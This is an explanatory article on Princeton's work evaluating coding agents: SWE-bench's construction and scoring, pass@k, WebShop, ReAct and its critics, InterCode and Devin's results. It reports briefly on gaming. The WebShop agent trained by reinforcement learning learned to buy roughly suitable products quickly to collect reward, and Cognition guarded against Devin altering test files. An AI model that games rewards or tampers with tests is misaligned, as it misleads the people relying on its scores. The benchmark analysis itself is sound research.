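# Princeton's work on evaluating coding agents and agent benchmarks

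## Coding agents, benchmarks and two Princeton groups

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, changes and runs code on its own, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Researchers evaluate these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Two groups at Princeton University have strongly influenced this evaluation. One works in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. It built some of the early agents and then SWE-bench, a test made from real bug reports that became the standard benchmark for coding agents. The other group, at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), criticised how the field ranks agents and then built its own leaderboard and measures.

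People outside computer science care about coding benchmarks because companies, journalists and policy makers quote the scores as evidence of how much AI can do unaided. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) made this link when they introduced their test in *SWE-bench*, writing that advances on it are steps towards models that are "more practical, intelligent, and autonomous". Ofir Press, a co-author, said in the abstract of his keynote *Towards Autonomous Language Model Systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all use SWE-bench. Sayash Kapoor, in *Developing rigorous AI evaluation for trustworthy science and policy*, calls evaluation central to policymaking but complains that evaluations fail to measure what matters. Nobody helps the agent during a test, but people have already chosen the task, described it in writing and written the checks used to judge the answer. A benchmark score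 is therefore at best indirect evidence of autonomy in the fuller sense, which means completing consequential work without a person directing, checking or repairing it.

### One bug in Sphinx

Most of the vocabulary can be explained with one real bug in Sphinx, a free program that makes documentation pages out of the notes programmers leave in their Python code. Sphinx's code is stored on the website GitHub in a repository, a collection of files with a record of every change to them. One Sphinx setting controls how the documentation lays out a function's inputs, or parameters. A user noticed that with this setting on, lists under the heading "Other Parameters" were formatted incorrectly.

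The user opened an issue, which is a post attached to the repository. *About issues*, a GitHub page, lists bug reports, new features and ideas as typical uses. This one was a fairly good bug report that included the code the user suspected, some lines for reproducing the error, and the versions of the software involved.

To fix an issue, contributors to a shared project normally change a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the usual process is that collaborators comment on the change line by line, automated checks run against it, the contributor revises it, and the project merges it once the reviews and required checks are satisfied. If the contributor puts a keyword such as "fixes" next to the issue in the pull request, GitHub closes the issue automatically.

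Many of those automated checks are unit tests. A unit test runs one small piece of a program on an input and compares the result with the known correct output. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes a simple example, a function that should add one to every number in a list. Given 1, 2, 3, it should return 2, 3, 4. If it returns anything else, the test fails, so nobody has to read the code to find out that it is wrong.

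Jimenez and colleagues gave a language model the Sphinx issue and the files that needed changing, and asked for a patch, a short text specifying which lines to remove and which to add. The model changed the right function, but its version formatted "Other Parameters" as though the setting were always on. The gold patch, the change Sphinx's developers made, checks the setting first. One of the tests checks the documentation that Sphinx produces with the setting off. The model's patch failed that test, so the whole attempt counted as a failure.

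A busy reviewer might well have approved that patch, since it handles the exact situation the user complained about. But if the tests had covered only the case where the setting is on, a wrong patch could have been scored as correct. Passing a test shows only that the program behaves properly in the cases that whoever wrote the test thought to check. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that code from language models can pass its tests and still be less thorough, efficient or readable than what a person would write.

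### From model to agent

In that attempt the model wrote its patch in one go, without searching the repository, and it could not run its code, so it was not an agent. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) say that a language model acts as an agent when it repeatedly takes actions in an environment and receives feedback. Given the same issue, an agent might search the repository for "Other Parameters", open the file it finds, edit the function, and write a small script that produces the documentation with the setting on and then off. If the second page looks wrong, the agent edits the function again. The benchmark's tests run only after the agent has submitted its patch.

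A language model on its own only produces text. If it writes a command to open a file, another program has to run the command and return the result to the model. The prompts, tools and control code that turn a model into an agent are called the scaffold. The scaffold's designers decide which commands exist, how much of a file the model sees at once, what happens after a bad edit and when the run has to stop. Yang and colleagues coined the term "agent-computer interface" for the commands and the format of their results.

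A rollout is one run of one agent on one task. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that a single rollout often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Model providers charge by the token, so a benchmark with hundreds of tasks can be expensive to run.

The same researchers treat the model, the scaffold and the benchmark as separate variables, which is a good habit for anyone reading a score. The same model in a different scaffold is a different agent, which may solve different tasks at a different price. A headline such as "model X fixes so many per cent of bugs" therefore omits the scaffold, which is part of the system being tested.

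### Scoring and pass@k

Before unit tests became the norm, researchers mostly graded machine-written code by how closely it matched a reference solution. Chen and colleagues, who worked mainly at OpenAI, argued that similarity is a poor measure of correctness. Any task has a huge number of correct programs, many of which look nothing like the reference, while a program that differs from it by one character may be broken. They proposed judging models' code by running it against tests, as human developers do with their own.

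Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 small Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote all the problems by hand because language models learn from a large part of GitHub, which already contains solutions to many programming puzzles. A model that has seen the answer may simply repeat it, a problem researchers call contamination. Each HumanEval problem asks for one self-contained function, which is very different from finding a bug in a project with thousands of files. SWE-bench also uses tests to judge code, but its tasks involve whole repositories. Its main metric, the resolve rate, is the share of tasks on which the submitted change passes all the required tests.

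There is a complication: language models usually give different answers to the same request. One attempt may work and the next may not. The standard way to handle this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The obvious way to estimate it would be to make k attempts and see whether any of them passes, but the answer then depends a lot on luck. Chen and colleagues instead make a larger number of attempts n, count the number c that pass, and calculate

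$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The lower bracket is the number of ways to pick k attempts from all n, and the upper one is the number of ways to pick k from the failures only. The fraction is the chance that a random pick of k contains no success, so subtracting it from one gives the chance of at least one success. The benchmark's score is the average of this chance over all tasks.

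If an agent tries the Sphinx bug five times and fixes it twice, pass@1 is 2/5, or 0.4. There are ten ways to pick two of the five attempts, and three of those pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7.

Computing 1 − 0.6², which is 0.64, treats 0.4 as the agent's true success rate. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased and gives estimates that are too low on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints the correct formula, but its example gives the result of the biased method. For a model that passes on 50 of 200 attempts, it puts pass@10 at about 0.94, while the correct formula gives 0.948.

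That difference matters much less than the jump from 0.25 on one attempt to about 0.95 on ten, which comes from the same model with the same abilities. As Chen and colleagues note, pass@k in effect assumes that someone who already knows the tests picks the best attempt. A developer with a new bug often has no such tests, so given ten candidate patches, one of which probably works, they still have to find out which one. Pass@1 is the relevant number for someone who hands over a task once and wants it done.

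### The people and the money

SWE-bench began in Karthik Narasimhan's lab. The lab is part of Princeton's natural language processing group, Princeton NLP, and its papers also carry the name of Princeton Language and Intelligence (PLI), a university initiative on language models. According to Princeton University's *Karthik Narasimhan*, he joined the faculty in 2018, after a doctorate at MIT and a year at OpenAI, where he contributed to the GPT language model. Carlos Jimenez and Shunyu Yao were doctoral students at Princeton, John Yang took his master's degree under Narasimhan, and Press worked with the lab as a postdoctoral researcher. Jimenez and Yang are equal first authors of both SWE-bench and SWE-agent.

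Much of this team has since dispersed, and several members have worked in the industry whose products the team tests. Yao went to OpenAI in June 2024 and became chief AI scientist of the Chinese company Tencent in December 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026). Narasimhan spent a sabbatical as head of research at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents. Alexander Wettig, another co-author, finished his doctorate in 2026 and went to Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, as his adviser Danqi Chen notes on her page. Jimenez has also finished his doctorate.

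Yang moved to Stanford for his doctorate and continued the work there, so SWE-bench is no longer solely a Princeton project. Its maintainers describe themselves on its GitHub page as researchers from both universities. Yang's newer benchmarks, CodeClash and ProgramBench, date from after his move.

In *RFC AI Agent Security*, a reply to an official request for information, CITP's researchers describe their role as nonpartisan research and analysis for policy makers, industry, journalists and the public. CITP's evaluation group is now called SAgE, for Science of Agent Evaluation. Its best-known members are Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor, and Kapoor, his doctoral student. The two also wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* and run a newsletter called *AI as Normal Technology*. They are on the more sceptical side of the public argument about how fast AI will change things, which is useful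 context for their criticism of other people's benchmarks, though that criticism should be judged on its evidence.

The Narasimhan lab mostly built agents and tests for them, while the CITP group has mostly studied the testing itself, asking what a score leaves out, what it costs and whether others can reproduce it. The group lists safety researchers among the intended users of its leaderboard site, *HAL*. Benedikt Stroebl, joint first author of the leaderboard paper with Kapoor, has left academic research. He is a founder of Rid, a start-up that sells people's unwanted things for them by text message, according to the investor Y Combinator in *Rid*. Kapoor will join the University of California, Berkeley, as an assistant professor in autumn 2027. Stephan Rabanser, a postdoctoral researcher, and Peter Kirgis, a research scientist, work on reliability in the current team.

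The two groups are easy to confuse, partly because their funding overlaps. A National Science Foundation grant and an Oracle research award supported both the SWE-bench and the SWE-agent papers. The SWE-bench team also thanks Open Philanthropy, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the cloud providers AWS and Modal, and OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is also among the funders of Princeton's SAgE group, along with Schmidt Sciences, PLI and two other Princeton programmes. Schmidt Sciences is also paying Narasimhan to develop tests of how reliable software engineering agents are, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Karthik Narasimhan*. OpenAI and Google give the SAgE group free credits for running their models.

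So at both groups, companies help pay for rankings that include their own models. Academics could hardly afford to test the most expensive models otherwise. The arrangement is less worrying because outsiders with enough time and money can check the results, using SWE-bench's published tasks and scoring code and the complete run logs that the SAgE group releases.

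## WebShop, ReAct and InterCode

SWE-bench grew out of earlier work in Narasimhan's lab on the more basic problem of how to get a language model to do things and how to tell automatically whether it has done them. WebShop (July 2022) is a simulated online shop for testing agents. ReAct (October 2022) is a way of prompting a model to act as an agent. InterCode (June 2023) tests agents that write and run code. Shunyu Yao worked on all three and, in *Research Statement*, presents them with SWE-bench as one research programme. The models in these papers and their scores are long out of date, but people still build agents and tests in similar ways.

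### WebShop

Web agents were hard to evaluate in 2022. Two shoppers can find the same lamp by different routes, so comparing an agent's clicks with a reference route isn't very useful, and paying people to judge every run costs too much. Yao therefore chose a task where a program can check the outcome, whatever route the agent took.

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is an imitation shopping site with 1,181,436 real products copied from Amazon, covering fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food. An agent can type a search or click a button, such as a product, a colour, a size or "Buy". Buying something ends the run.

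The researchers hired crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write the shopping requests. Each worker saw a product with its title, category, attributes and options and, without copying the whole title, wrote an instruction that would lead an automatic shopper to it. This produced 12,087 instructions, about 16 words long on average. One asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, with puffy soles, for less than 90 dollars.

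Behind each instruction is a checklist that the agent never sees. For the sneakers it has two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and the price limit. When the agent buys something, a program works out the reward:

$$r = m \cdot \frac{a + o + p}{n + 1}$$

Here a and o count the requested attributes and options that the purchase has, and p is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The instruction asks for a total of n attributes and options, so the denominator is the maximum number of points. Waterproof sneakers in the right colour for 80 dollars, but with hard soles, get three points out of four, or 0.75. The factor m lowers the reward if the agent buys the wrong kind of product, which can still have the requested attributes and options. For example, butter and plant-based meat can both be "cruelty-free" and come in packs of two.

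Yao and colleagues report the average reward, multiplied by 100, as the score. The success rate is stricter, because it counts only purchases with a full reward of 1. Any product that meets every requirement counts as a success, even if it isn't the one the crowd worker saw.

WebShop's agents used language models that were small for their time. One model wrote the searches and another chose which buttons to click. After training on 1,012 recorded human shopping sessions, the most successful agent met every requirement on 29.1% of the 500 test instructions. Human experts, the best seven of 13 trained crowd workers, did so on 59.6%. A simple rule that searches for the whole instruction and buys the first result did so on 9.6%.

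The experts failed at four in ten shopping tasks. The researchers blame this partly on the workers' impatience, but the shop itself also limits success. They wrote a program that could see the hidden checklists and tried every product and option in a set of search results. Given the experts' own final searches, the program succeeded only 87.8% of the time, so for roughly one instruction in eight, those searches turned up nothing that earned full marks.

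The researchers then trained the agent further by reinforcement learning, in which it practised on its own and learned from the rewards. Its average score rose from 59.9 to 62.4, which would look like an improvement on its own, but its success rate fell from 29.1% to 28.7%. It visited about half as many pages per run and chose the wrong options more often. It had apparently learned that quickly buying a roughly suitable product earned a fairly high reward.

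The agents could also shop on real sites without retraining. The one trained only on human sessions succeeded on 27% of 100 instructions on Amazon and 21% on eBay, but people had to score those purchases by hand. The simulated shop scores purchases automatically, and this was WebShop's main legacy to the coding benchmarks. Some of the same authors later built τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

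### ReAct

Yao's next project came out of an internship at Google. Researchers already knew that a language model often answers better if it writes out its reasoning first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. But a model that only reasons can't look anything up, and it may make up the facts it needs. Other researchers had models choose actions, usually without writing down any reasoning. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined reasoning and acting.

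At each step t, an agent chooses an action from a set A based on its context, which is everything it has seen and done so far. ReAct enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, so the agent can also choose to write a thought. A thought doesn't affect the outside world, but it is added to the context that the model reads before choosing its next step.

ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, shows how this works. In one worked example from ReAct's prompt, reproduced in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), the agent has to put a spray bottle on the toilet. Its first thought is a plan to find a spray bottle, take it, and put it on the toilet. In another thought, it lists likely places, including the cabinets and the countertop, and decides to start with cabinet 1. Its action is to go there, and the game returns the observation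 that cabinet 1 holds a cloth and some soap. A little later the agent opens cabinet 2 and sees a candle and a spray bottle. It writes the thought that it has found the bottle and needs to take it next, then takes it.

The model gets two examples of this kind, followed by a new task, and continues the pattern without extra training. The main experiments used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

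To find out what combining reasoning and acting adds, Yao and colleagues deleted parts of the same examples. One version left out the thoughts, so the model only acted, and another left out the actions and observations, so it only reasoned. HotpotQA has questions that need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and FEVER has claims to check against Wikipedia. On both, the model could search for an article, look up a phrase in it and give an answer.

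| Success rate with PaLM | Acting only | Reasoning only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 25.7% | 29.4% | 27.4% |
| FEVER | 58.9% | 56.3% | 60.9% |
| ALFWorld, best prompt | 45% | – | 71% |
| WebShop | 30.1% | – | 40.0% |

ReAct's question-answering results are not very impressive. It did worse than plain reasoning on HotpotQA and slightly better on FEVER, while systems trained specially for those datasets reached 67.5% and 89.5%, respectively. The best HotpotQA result from prompting, 35.1%, came from trying ReAct first and, if it had no answer after seven steps, having the model reason its way to 21 separate answers and taking the most common one.

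ReAct did much better on tasks that require a lot of acting. On ALFWorld, the best of its six prompts scored 71%, and even the worst scored 48%, ahead of the best acting-only prompt. On WebShop, a prompt with a single example beat agents trained on a thousand human sessions, though it was well behind human experts.

The researchers also read 200 HotpotQA runs by hand, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. When the model only reasoned, 56% of its failures involved made-up facts or reasoning, while none of ReAct's did. However, 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16% when the model only reasoned, and often the model had got stuck repeating the same thought and action. In another 23% of ReAct's failures, the search found nothing useful. ReAct's way of failing is arguably better, since a reader can spot a stuck agent more easily than a plausible invention.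 For both methods, more than a quarter of the answers counted as failures were right but didn't match the wording of the official answer.

### Do the thoughts do the work?

The most detailed criticism of ReAct comes from Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) at Arizona State University. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, they reran ReAct's ALFWorld set-up on newer models and changed only the examples in the prompt. They published an extended version in 2025 that added WebShop and an acting-only comparison.

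In one variant they moved all the thoughts to the beginning, before any action. In another they replaced useful thoughts with a placebo, such as advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. They also tried examples from a different type of household task, for instance showing the model how to examine an object and then asking it to put one somewhere. These are the ALFWorld success rates that Bhambri and colleagues report:

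| Model | Acting only | ReAct | Thoughts first | Placebo thoughts | Examples of another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3% | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44% | 50.7% | 61.9% | 41% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 70.0% | 26.7% | 40.0% | 36.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 56.6% | 50% | 30% | 6.6% |

"On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models" attributes ReAct's success mostly to the model copying examples that closely resemble its task. It concludes that neither the content of the thoughts nor mixing them with actions explains the success.

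GPT-4 won 70% of the games without thoughts and only 26.7% with them, a gap that is hard to explain away. But the table's results are more mixed than the conclusion suggests. Claude did better with ReAct than by acting alone, and lost almost half its successes when placebos replaced the thoughts. GPT-4 and Claude also played only 60 games per variant, so Claude's lead with ReAct is only eight games.

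The resemblance between examples and tasks matters a great deal, since every model's score fell sharply without it. But it can't explain the gap that Yao and colleagues found with PaLM, because their acting-only prompts used the same examples with the thoughts removed. The drop shows that prompting by example was brittle in general. GPT-3.5-Turbo also fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when it had all its thoughts at the beginning and saw examples of another task.

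The WebShop half of the criticism is weak. No model got above 8% with any prompt, whereas buying the first search result got 9.6% in the original paper. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that choosing instructions at random made them less similar to the prompt's example, but that doesn't explain why the models did worse than a rule that uses no examples. Something else probably went wrong, perhaps in how the models' output reached the shop. A problem of that kind did occur on ALFWorld, where GPT-4o scored zero with every prompt because it kept adding explanations that the game couldn't read as commands.

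The original ReAct paper offers some evidence that the content of thoughts matters. When the researchers limited PaLM's thoughts to describing the current situation and what remained to be done, its best ALFWorld result dropped from 71% to 53%. Google has since retired PaLM, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Yao and his co-authors seem not to have published a reply to the criticism.

ReAct's thoughts helped some models and hurt others. That also weakens the paper's claim that people could read the thoughts to understand why an agent acted as it did. Bhambri and colleagues found that after GPT-3.5-Instruct wrote a thought, its next action was invalid 40% of the time, so a sensible-looking thought in an agent's log may have had little to do with what the agent did next.

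### The loop in 2026

ReAct still spread. Yao describes it as the basis of AutoGPT, an early program for running a language model as an agent, and as the core of LangChain, a widely used package for building applications on language models. According to JetBrains' *What is a ReAct agent?*, the pattern is common in agents that companies use. Phoenix's developer guide *ReAct*, updated in July 2026, calls it the loop underneath most agents.

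Agents still use ReAct's loop of reasoning and acting, but often without its original prompt. Leading models now have built-in ways to request tools, and many reason before they act without being shown examples. IBM notes that developers don't strictly need ReAct's original prompting to build a ReAct agent, and the software vendor Respan calls the text format "mostly historical curiosity". Another vendor, Future AGI, warns that telling a model to think step by step when it already does so makes it reason twice, which doubles the cost and often makes the result worse.

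The meaning of "ReAct" has also changed. LangGraph, a library for building agents, offers a basic "ReAct agent" with one step that calls the model and another that runs the tools. It has no separate step for thoughts, as a user of the Hugging Face forum pointed out in *Making a model "think" before doing a tool call (ReAct paper)*.

For Phoenix, the defining feature of ReAct is that the agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. The Arizona criticism doesn't apply to that feature, because the acting-only agents in those experiments also ran in a loop and saw every observation. The dispute was about ReAct's written thought, whose role model developers have since largely filled through training.

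### InterCode

Programming suits this loop well because running any piece of code gives an exact result. But in most coding benchmarks in early 2023, models still had to give a finished answer in a single attempt. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) turned existing datasets of this kind into interactive tasks.

InterCode describes coding as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard reinforcement learning model for an agent that can't see everything about its situation. The state is the condition of the computer, including its files and databases. An action is a piece of code or the command "submit". The observation is whatever the computer prints in response, which may be an error message. After the agent submits, a program gives a reward between 0 and 1.

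All this happens inside a Docker container, an isolated environment that researchers can recreate on other machines. If an agent deletes the wrong files, the damage stays inside the container, and the next run can start from a clean copy. That matters even more for capture the flag, a hacking game in which players search for hidden text. Yang and colleagues showed GPT-4 solving one such puzzle in their framework.

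The benchmark has 200 tasks in Bash, the command language of many Linux computers, 1,034 in the database language SQL and 117 in Python. Each language has its own scoring. The Python tasks use unit tests. For Bash, the scoring program compares both the printed answer and the changes to files with those of a reference solution, so an agent that answers correctly but alters an unrelated file loses marks. For SQL the reward is

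$$r = \frac{|A \cap G|}{|A \cup G|} \cdot \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

where A is the set of rows that the agent's last query returned and G is the set that the reference query returns. The first fraction measures how far they overlap. The second depends on Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the shared rows are in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. Suppose the correct answer has four rows and the agent returns three of them, in order, plus a wrong one. The sets share three rows out of five different ones, so the reward is 0.6. As in WebShop, only a reward of 1 counts as success.

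GPT-4 solved 9.1% of InterCode's SQL tasks with one attempt, and 73.7% when it could run its code, see the result and try again for up to ten turns. On the Bash tasks, the same change raised its success rate from 34.0% to 48.5%.

Much of the SQL gain, though, probably came from letting the model explore the database. In the one-attempt version, it had to write a query without knowing the names of the tables or columns. The researchers checked this by giving some models the full layout of the tables at the start. GPT-3.5 then solved 67.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 72.8% with retries, a gain of about five points, compared with almost 37 without the layout. They don't report the same check for GPT-4.

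The retry method also had an unusual advantage because the run stopped as soon as the reward reached 1. As with pass@k, the evaluation used the correct answer to choose which attempt counted.

This makes InterCode's test of ReAct hard to interpret. With GPT-3.5, ReAct solved 58.7% of the SQL tasks, against 47.3% for simple retries, but only 20.5% of the Bash tasks, against 46.5%. The ReAct agent had to decide when it was finished, while the scoring program stopped the retrying agent. That difference makes ReAct's lead on SQL more impressive, and some of its deficit on Bash may come from stopping too early. Success rates levelled off in later turns, when the models often repeated earlier actions or ignored what they had just seen, much as PaLM had got stuck on HotpotQA.

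InterCode's lasting contribution was to make running code part of the task, so that an agent could explore and correct itself before submitting. Jimenez and Yang's SWE-agent later let models do the same in whole repositories. InterCode's tasks were fairly easy, however. They came from existing datasets, and Yao complains that coding benchmarks of the time often set problems a programmer could solve in ten lines. The group turned to GitHub for harder tasks when it built SWE-bench.

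## SWE-bench: real bug reports as a test

In 2023, coding tests still resembled HumanEval, and Jimenez and colleagues complained that such problems take at most tens of lines to solve. Much of a programmer's work involves finding the few lines to change in other people's large programs without breaking the rest. A model can score very well on puzzles and still be hopeless at this. In a 2026 podcast interview, Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2*, Yang said the older tests were realistic preparation for LeetCode, a website of interview-style programming questions, but "this is not what we do day to day".

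The team wanted a benchmark that was hard to pass and easy to grade. Yang and Jimenez couldn't afford to have people write the tests, as OpenAI had for HumanEval, so they looked for existing ones. GitHub has many, because developers who fix a bug often add a test to make sure it stays fixed. Yang recalls that the two sketched the idea on a whiteboard in one day in June 2023 and had collected the tasks about a month later. Getting everything to run reliably took another three or four months.

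### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

The researchers started from a list of the most downloaded Python packages, since popular projects tend to be well documented and well organized. They chose 12 repositories, including Django (for building websites), SymPy (algebra), scikit-learn (machine learning), and Sphinx, the source of the "Other Parameters" bug. Together the 12 had 93,139 pull requests.

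A pull request stayed in the pool only if the project had merged it, it resolved at least one issue (a program looked for phrases such as "fixes #24"), and it changed a test file. That left 11,407 pull requests, about one in eight.

The team then turned each of these into a task. Each task starts from the repository as it was just before the pull request. The model gets the text of the issue, without anything posted after the developer began work on the fix, because later comments might give the solution away. A script separates the developer's changes to test files, which become the hidden tests, from all other changes, which become the gold patch.

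Finally, for each candidate task, the researchers installed the old version of the software, ran the hidden tests, applied the gold patch and ran the tests again. They discarded a task if any step crashed or if no test went from failing to passing. They also discarded tasks whose tests call a function or class that the gold patch introduced, because nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, roughly one for every 40 pull requests.

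Django supplies 850 of SWE-bench's tasks and SymPy 386, so these two projects account for more than half of any overall score, while the web framework Flask supplies only 11. In the median task, the issue is 140 words long and the repository has almost 1,900 files and 400,000 lines of code. The gold patch changes about 15 lines, usually in a single function, so finding where to make the change is a large part of the problem.

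### Two kinds of test

Each task has fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied. They check whether a proposed change fixes the issue. Most tasks also have pass-to-pass tests, which pass before and after the gold patch and check that the change hasn't broken something else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

If F is the set of fail-to-pass tests for task i and P the set of pass-to-pass tests, the resolve rate over N tasks is

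$$\text{resolve rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{every test in } F_i \cup P_i \text{ passes}\right]$$

The bold 1 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. WebShop gave an agent 0.75 for sneakers with three of the four requested features, but SWE-bench gives 0 for a patch that passes 51 of 52 tests.

### An astronomy bug, from report to verdict

Astropy is a Python library for astronomers that can read QDP files, a text format for tables of measurements. A command such as "READ SERR 1 2" near the top of a QDP file specifies which columns have error values. A user reported that Astropy accepted this command only in capitals, although the QDP program ignores case and people often type these files by hand. The user attached an example with "read serr 1 2" on one line and four numbers on the next. Astropy failed to read it and reported an "Unrecognized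 QDP line".

Astropy recognises such lines with a regular expression, a pattern that describes what text should look like. The developers' gold patch changed two lines of code. One change made the pattern ignore case, and the other made Astropy accept "no" as well as "NO", which marks a missing value in a QDP table. The task has one fail-to-pass test and eight pass-to-pass tests.

The researchers gave the issue and the right file to Claude 2, a model Anthropic released in 2023. It found the pattern, `READ [TS]ERR`, and changed it to `read [ts]err`. The user's command would now match, but commands in capitals, which had worked before, no longer would.

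To score the attempt, a program restored the old code, added the hidden tests, applied the model's patch and ran the tests. The patch failed the new test and some of the old ones, so the task counted as unresolved. Claude 2 couldn't run code. If it had been able to run Astropy's existing tests, the failures would have shown that its patch broke something.

### The first results

No model of 2023 could read a repository of 400,000 lines at once, so the researchers had to choose which files to show. One method used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks files by the words they share with the issue and gives more weight to rare words. The other, "oracle" retrieval, showed the model exactly the files that the gold patch had edited. Nobody has that information for a new bug, so the oracle results measure how well models do when they are given the right files. Each model had one attempt per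 task.

| Model | Resolved, keyword search | Resolved, oracle files | Tasks with a patch that could be applied, oracle files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.96% | 4.80% | 62.8% |
| SWE-Llama 13B | 0.70% | 3.97% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4 (a quarter of the tasks) | 0.00% | 1.74% | 34.0% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.17% | 0.52% | 21.8% |

Claude 2's 1.96% comes to 45 tasks out of 2,294. The team could only afford to run GPT-4 on a random quarter of them.

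The team made its own model, SWE-Llama, by further training CodeLlama, an open model for writing code, to produce a patch from an issue and a set of files. SWE-Llama came close to Claude 2 when given the oracle files, but did much worse with files found by keyword search. This is probably because it was trained only on files that needed changing, so it learned to edit every file it was given, and most files found by keyword search don't need changes.

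Many failures came from the patch format, which is strict and requires correct line positions, and had little to do with understanding the bug. Given the oracle files, GPT-4 wrote 462 patches, and 267 of them (58%) couldn't be applied even after a program tried to repair them. Rewriting whole files avoids this format, but Claude 2 did worse that way, resolving 2.2% of the tasks.

The researchers sorted 1,078 of Claude 2's oracle patches by what happened when the tests ran:

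| Outcome | Patches |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 110 |
| Fixed the issue but broke something else | 26 |
| Passed some of the tests for the fix | 35 |
| Passed none of them, broke nothing | 471 |
| Passed none of them and broke something | 436 |

Near misses were rare. Of the 968 failures, 907 didn't pass a single test for the fix, so partial credit would hardly have changed the results. Without the pass-to-pass tests, however, the 26 patches in the second row would have counted as successes, and Claude 2's score would have been 5.9% instead of 4.8%.

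The models also wrote less than the developers. Claude 2's patches averaged about 20 lines, including unchanged lines quoted for context, against 44 for the developers' patches on the same tasks. The models tended to fix exactly what the issue described and to ignore tools the project already had. In one scikit-learn task, the software was supposed to convert true-or-false data into numbers. Claude 2 wrote a new function, while the developers switched on an option in a function that the code was already calling. Claude 2's version passed every test, so it scores the same as theirs on the benchmark.

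The team also checked whether models did better on old issues, whose fixes they might have seen in training. Claude 2 resolved 4.5% of the issues from before 2018 and the same share of those from 2023, and the researchers concluded that models couldn't do well by memorising fixes. That evidence is thin, because the two results represent four and 11 solved tasks, respectively, and a model that can barely use what it remembers won't show much of a trend. Contamination became a more serious question as scores rose.

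These experiments did not use agents. The researchers called their methods the simplest possible baselines and suggested that models might do better if they could test a fix before submitting it.

### Devin

SWE-bench came out in October 2023. According to Latent Space's *[State of Code Evals] After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks*, the notes to another interview with Yang, the field mostly ignored it for the first five months. Some colleagues told Yang that the task looked impossible and that models might never manage it.

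Cognition, a start-up, changed that in March 2024 with Devin, which it advertised as the first AI software engineer. Two weeks earlier, someone at the company had emailed Yang to say that they had "a good number". Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* reported a SWE-bench score of 13.86%. The previous best was 1.96%, or 4.80% for models that had been told which files to edit.

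Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes how Devin attempted a random quarter of the benchmark and resolved 79 of 570 tasks. Devin received the issue and a copy of the repository, navigated the files on its own, and had up to 45 minutes per task. SWE-bench was designed for models that answer once, so Cognition had to adapt it. A repository normally contains its whole history, where an agent might find the official fix, so Cognition deleted everything later than the task's starting point. It also restored the test files after each run in case Devin had changed them. Devin could still have found fixes on the internet, so Cognition checked the successful runs for this by hand.

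With 570 tasks, chance could move the score by about three percentage points either way, far too little to explain the lead over 4.80%. The cause of the lead is less clear. Devin could run code and correct itself, and 72% of its successes took more than ten minutes, which Cognition reads as a sign that repeated attempts help. But it may also have used a stronger model than Claude 2. The Decoder, in *Cognition unveils AI powered software developer Devin for better programming*, called the score "not outstanding" and noted that the comparison left out newer models such as Claude 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, and that Cognition hadn't disclosed which models Devin ran on. Because the result compares a whole product with older models that had no tools, it doesn't show how much of the lead came from the scaffold and how much from the model.

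This hardly mattered for the benchmark. A company had launched a product with a SWE-bench score as its main evidence, and its competitors now had a score to beat. On 2 April the Princeton team released its own agent, SWE-agent, which scored 12.47% on the full set, and made the code public. By June OpenAI was helping to rebuild the scoring software. Yang's interviewers at Latent Space date the "arms race" among coding agents from Devin's launch. The timing fits, although agents that could score above a few per cent were probably about to appear anyway.

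SWE-bench was also practical for such a race because its tasks were public, its scoring was automatic, and the low starting scores left plenty of room for improvement. Anyone who knew GitHub could understand the claim that an agent had fixed one real bug in seven.

### Repairs and extensions

As more people used SWE-bench, complaints about its cost grew, so the team created SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks from 11 of the 12 repositories. They removed tasks whose issues contained images or links or had descriptions shorter than 40 words. They also removed tasks whose gold patch touched more than one file or changed code in more than three places. They then drew the 300 at random from the rest.

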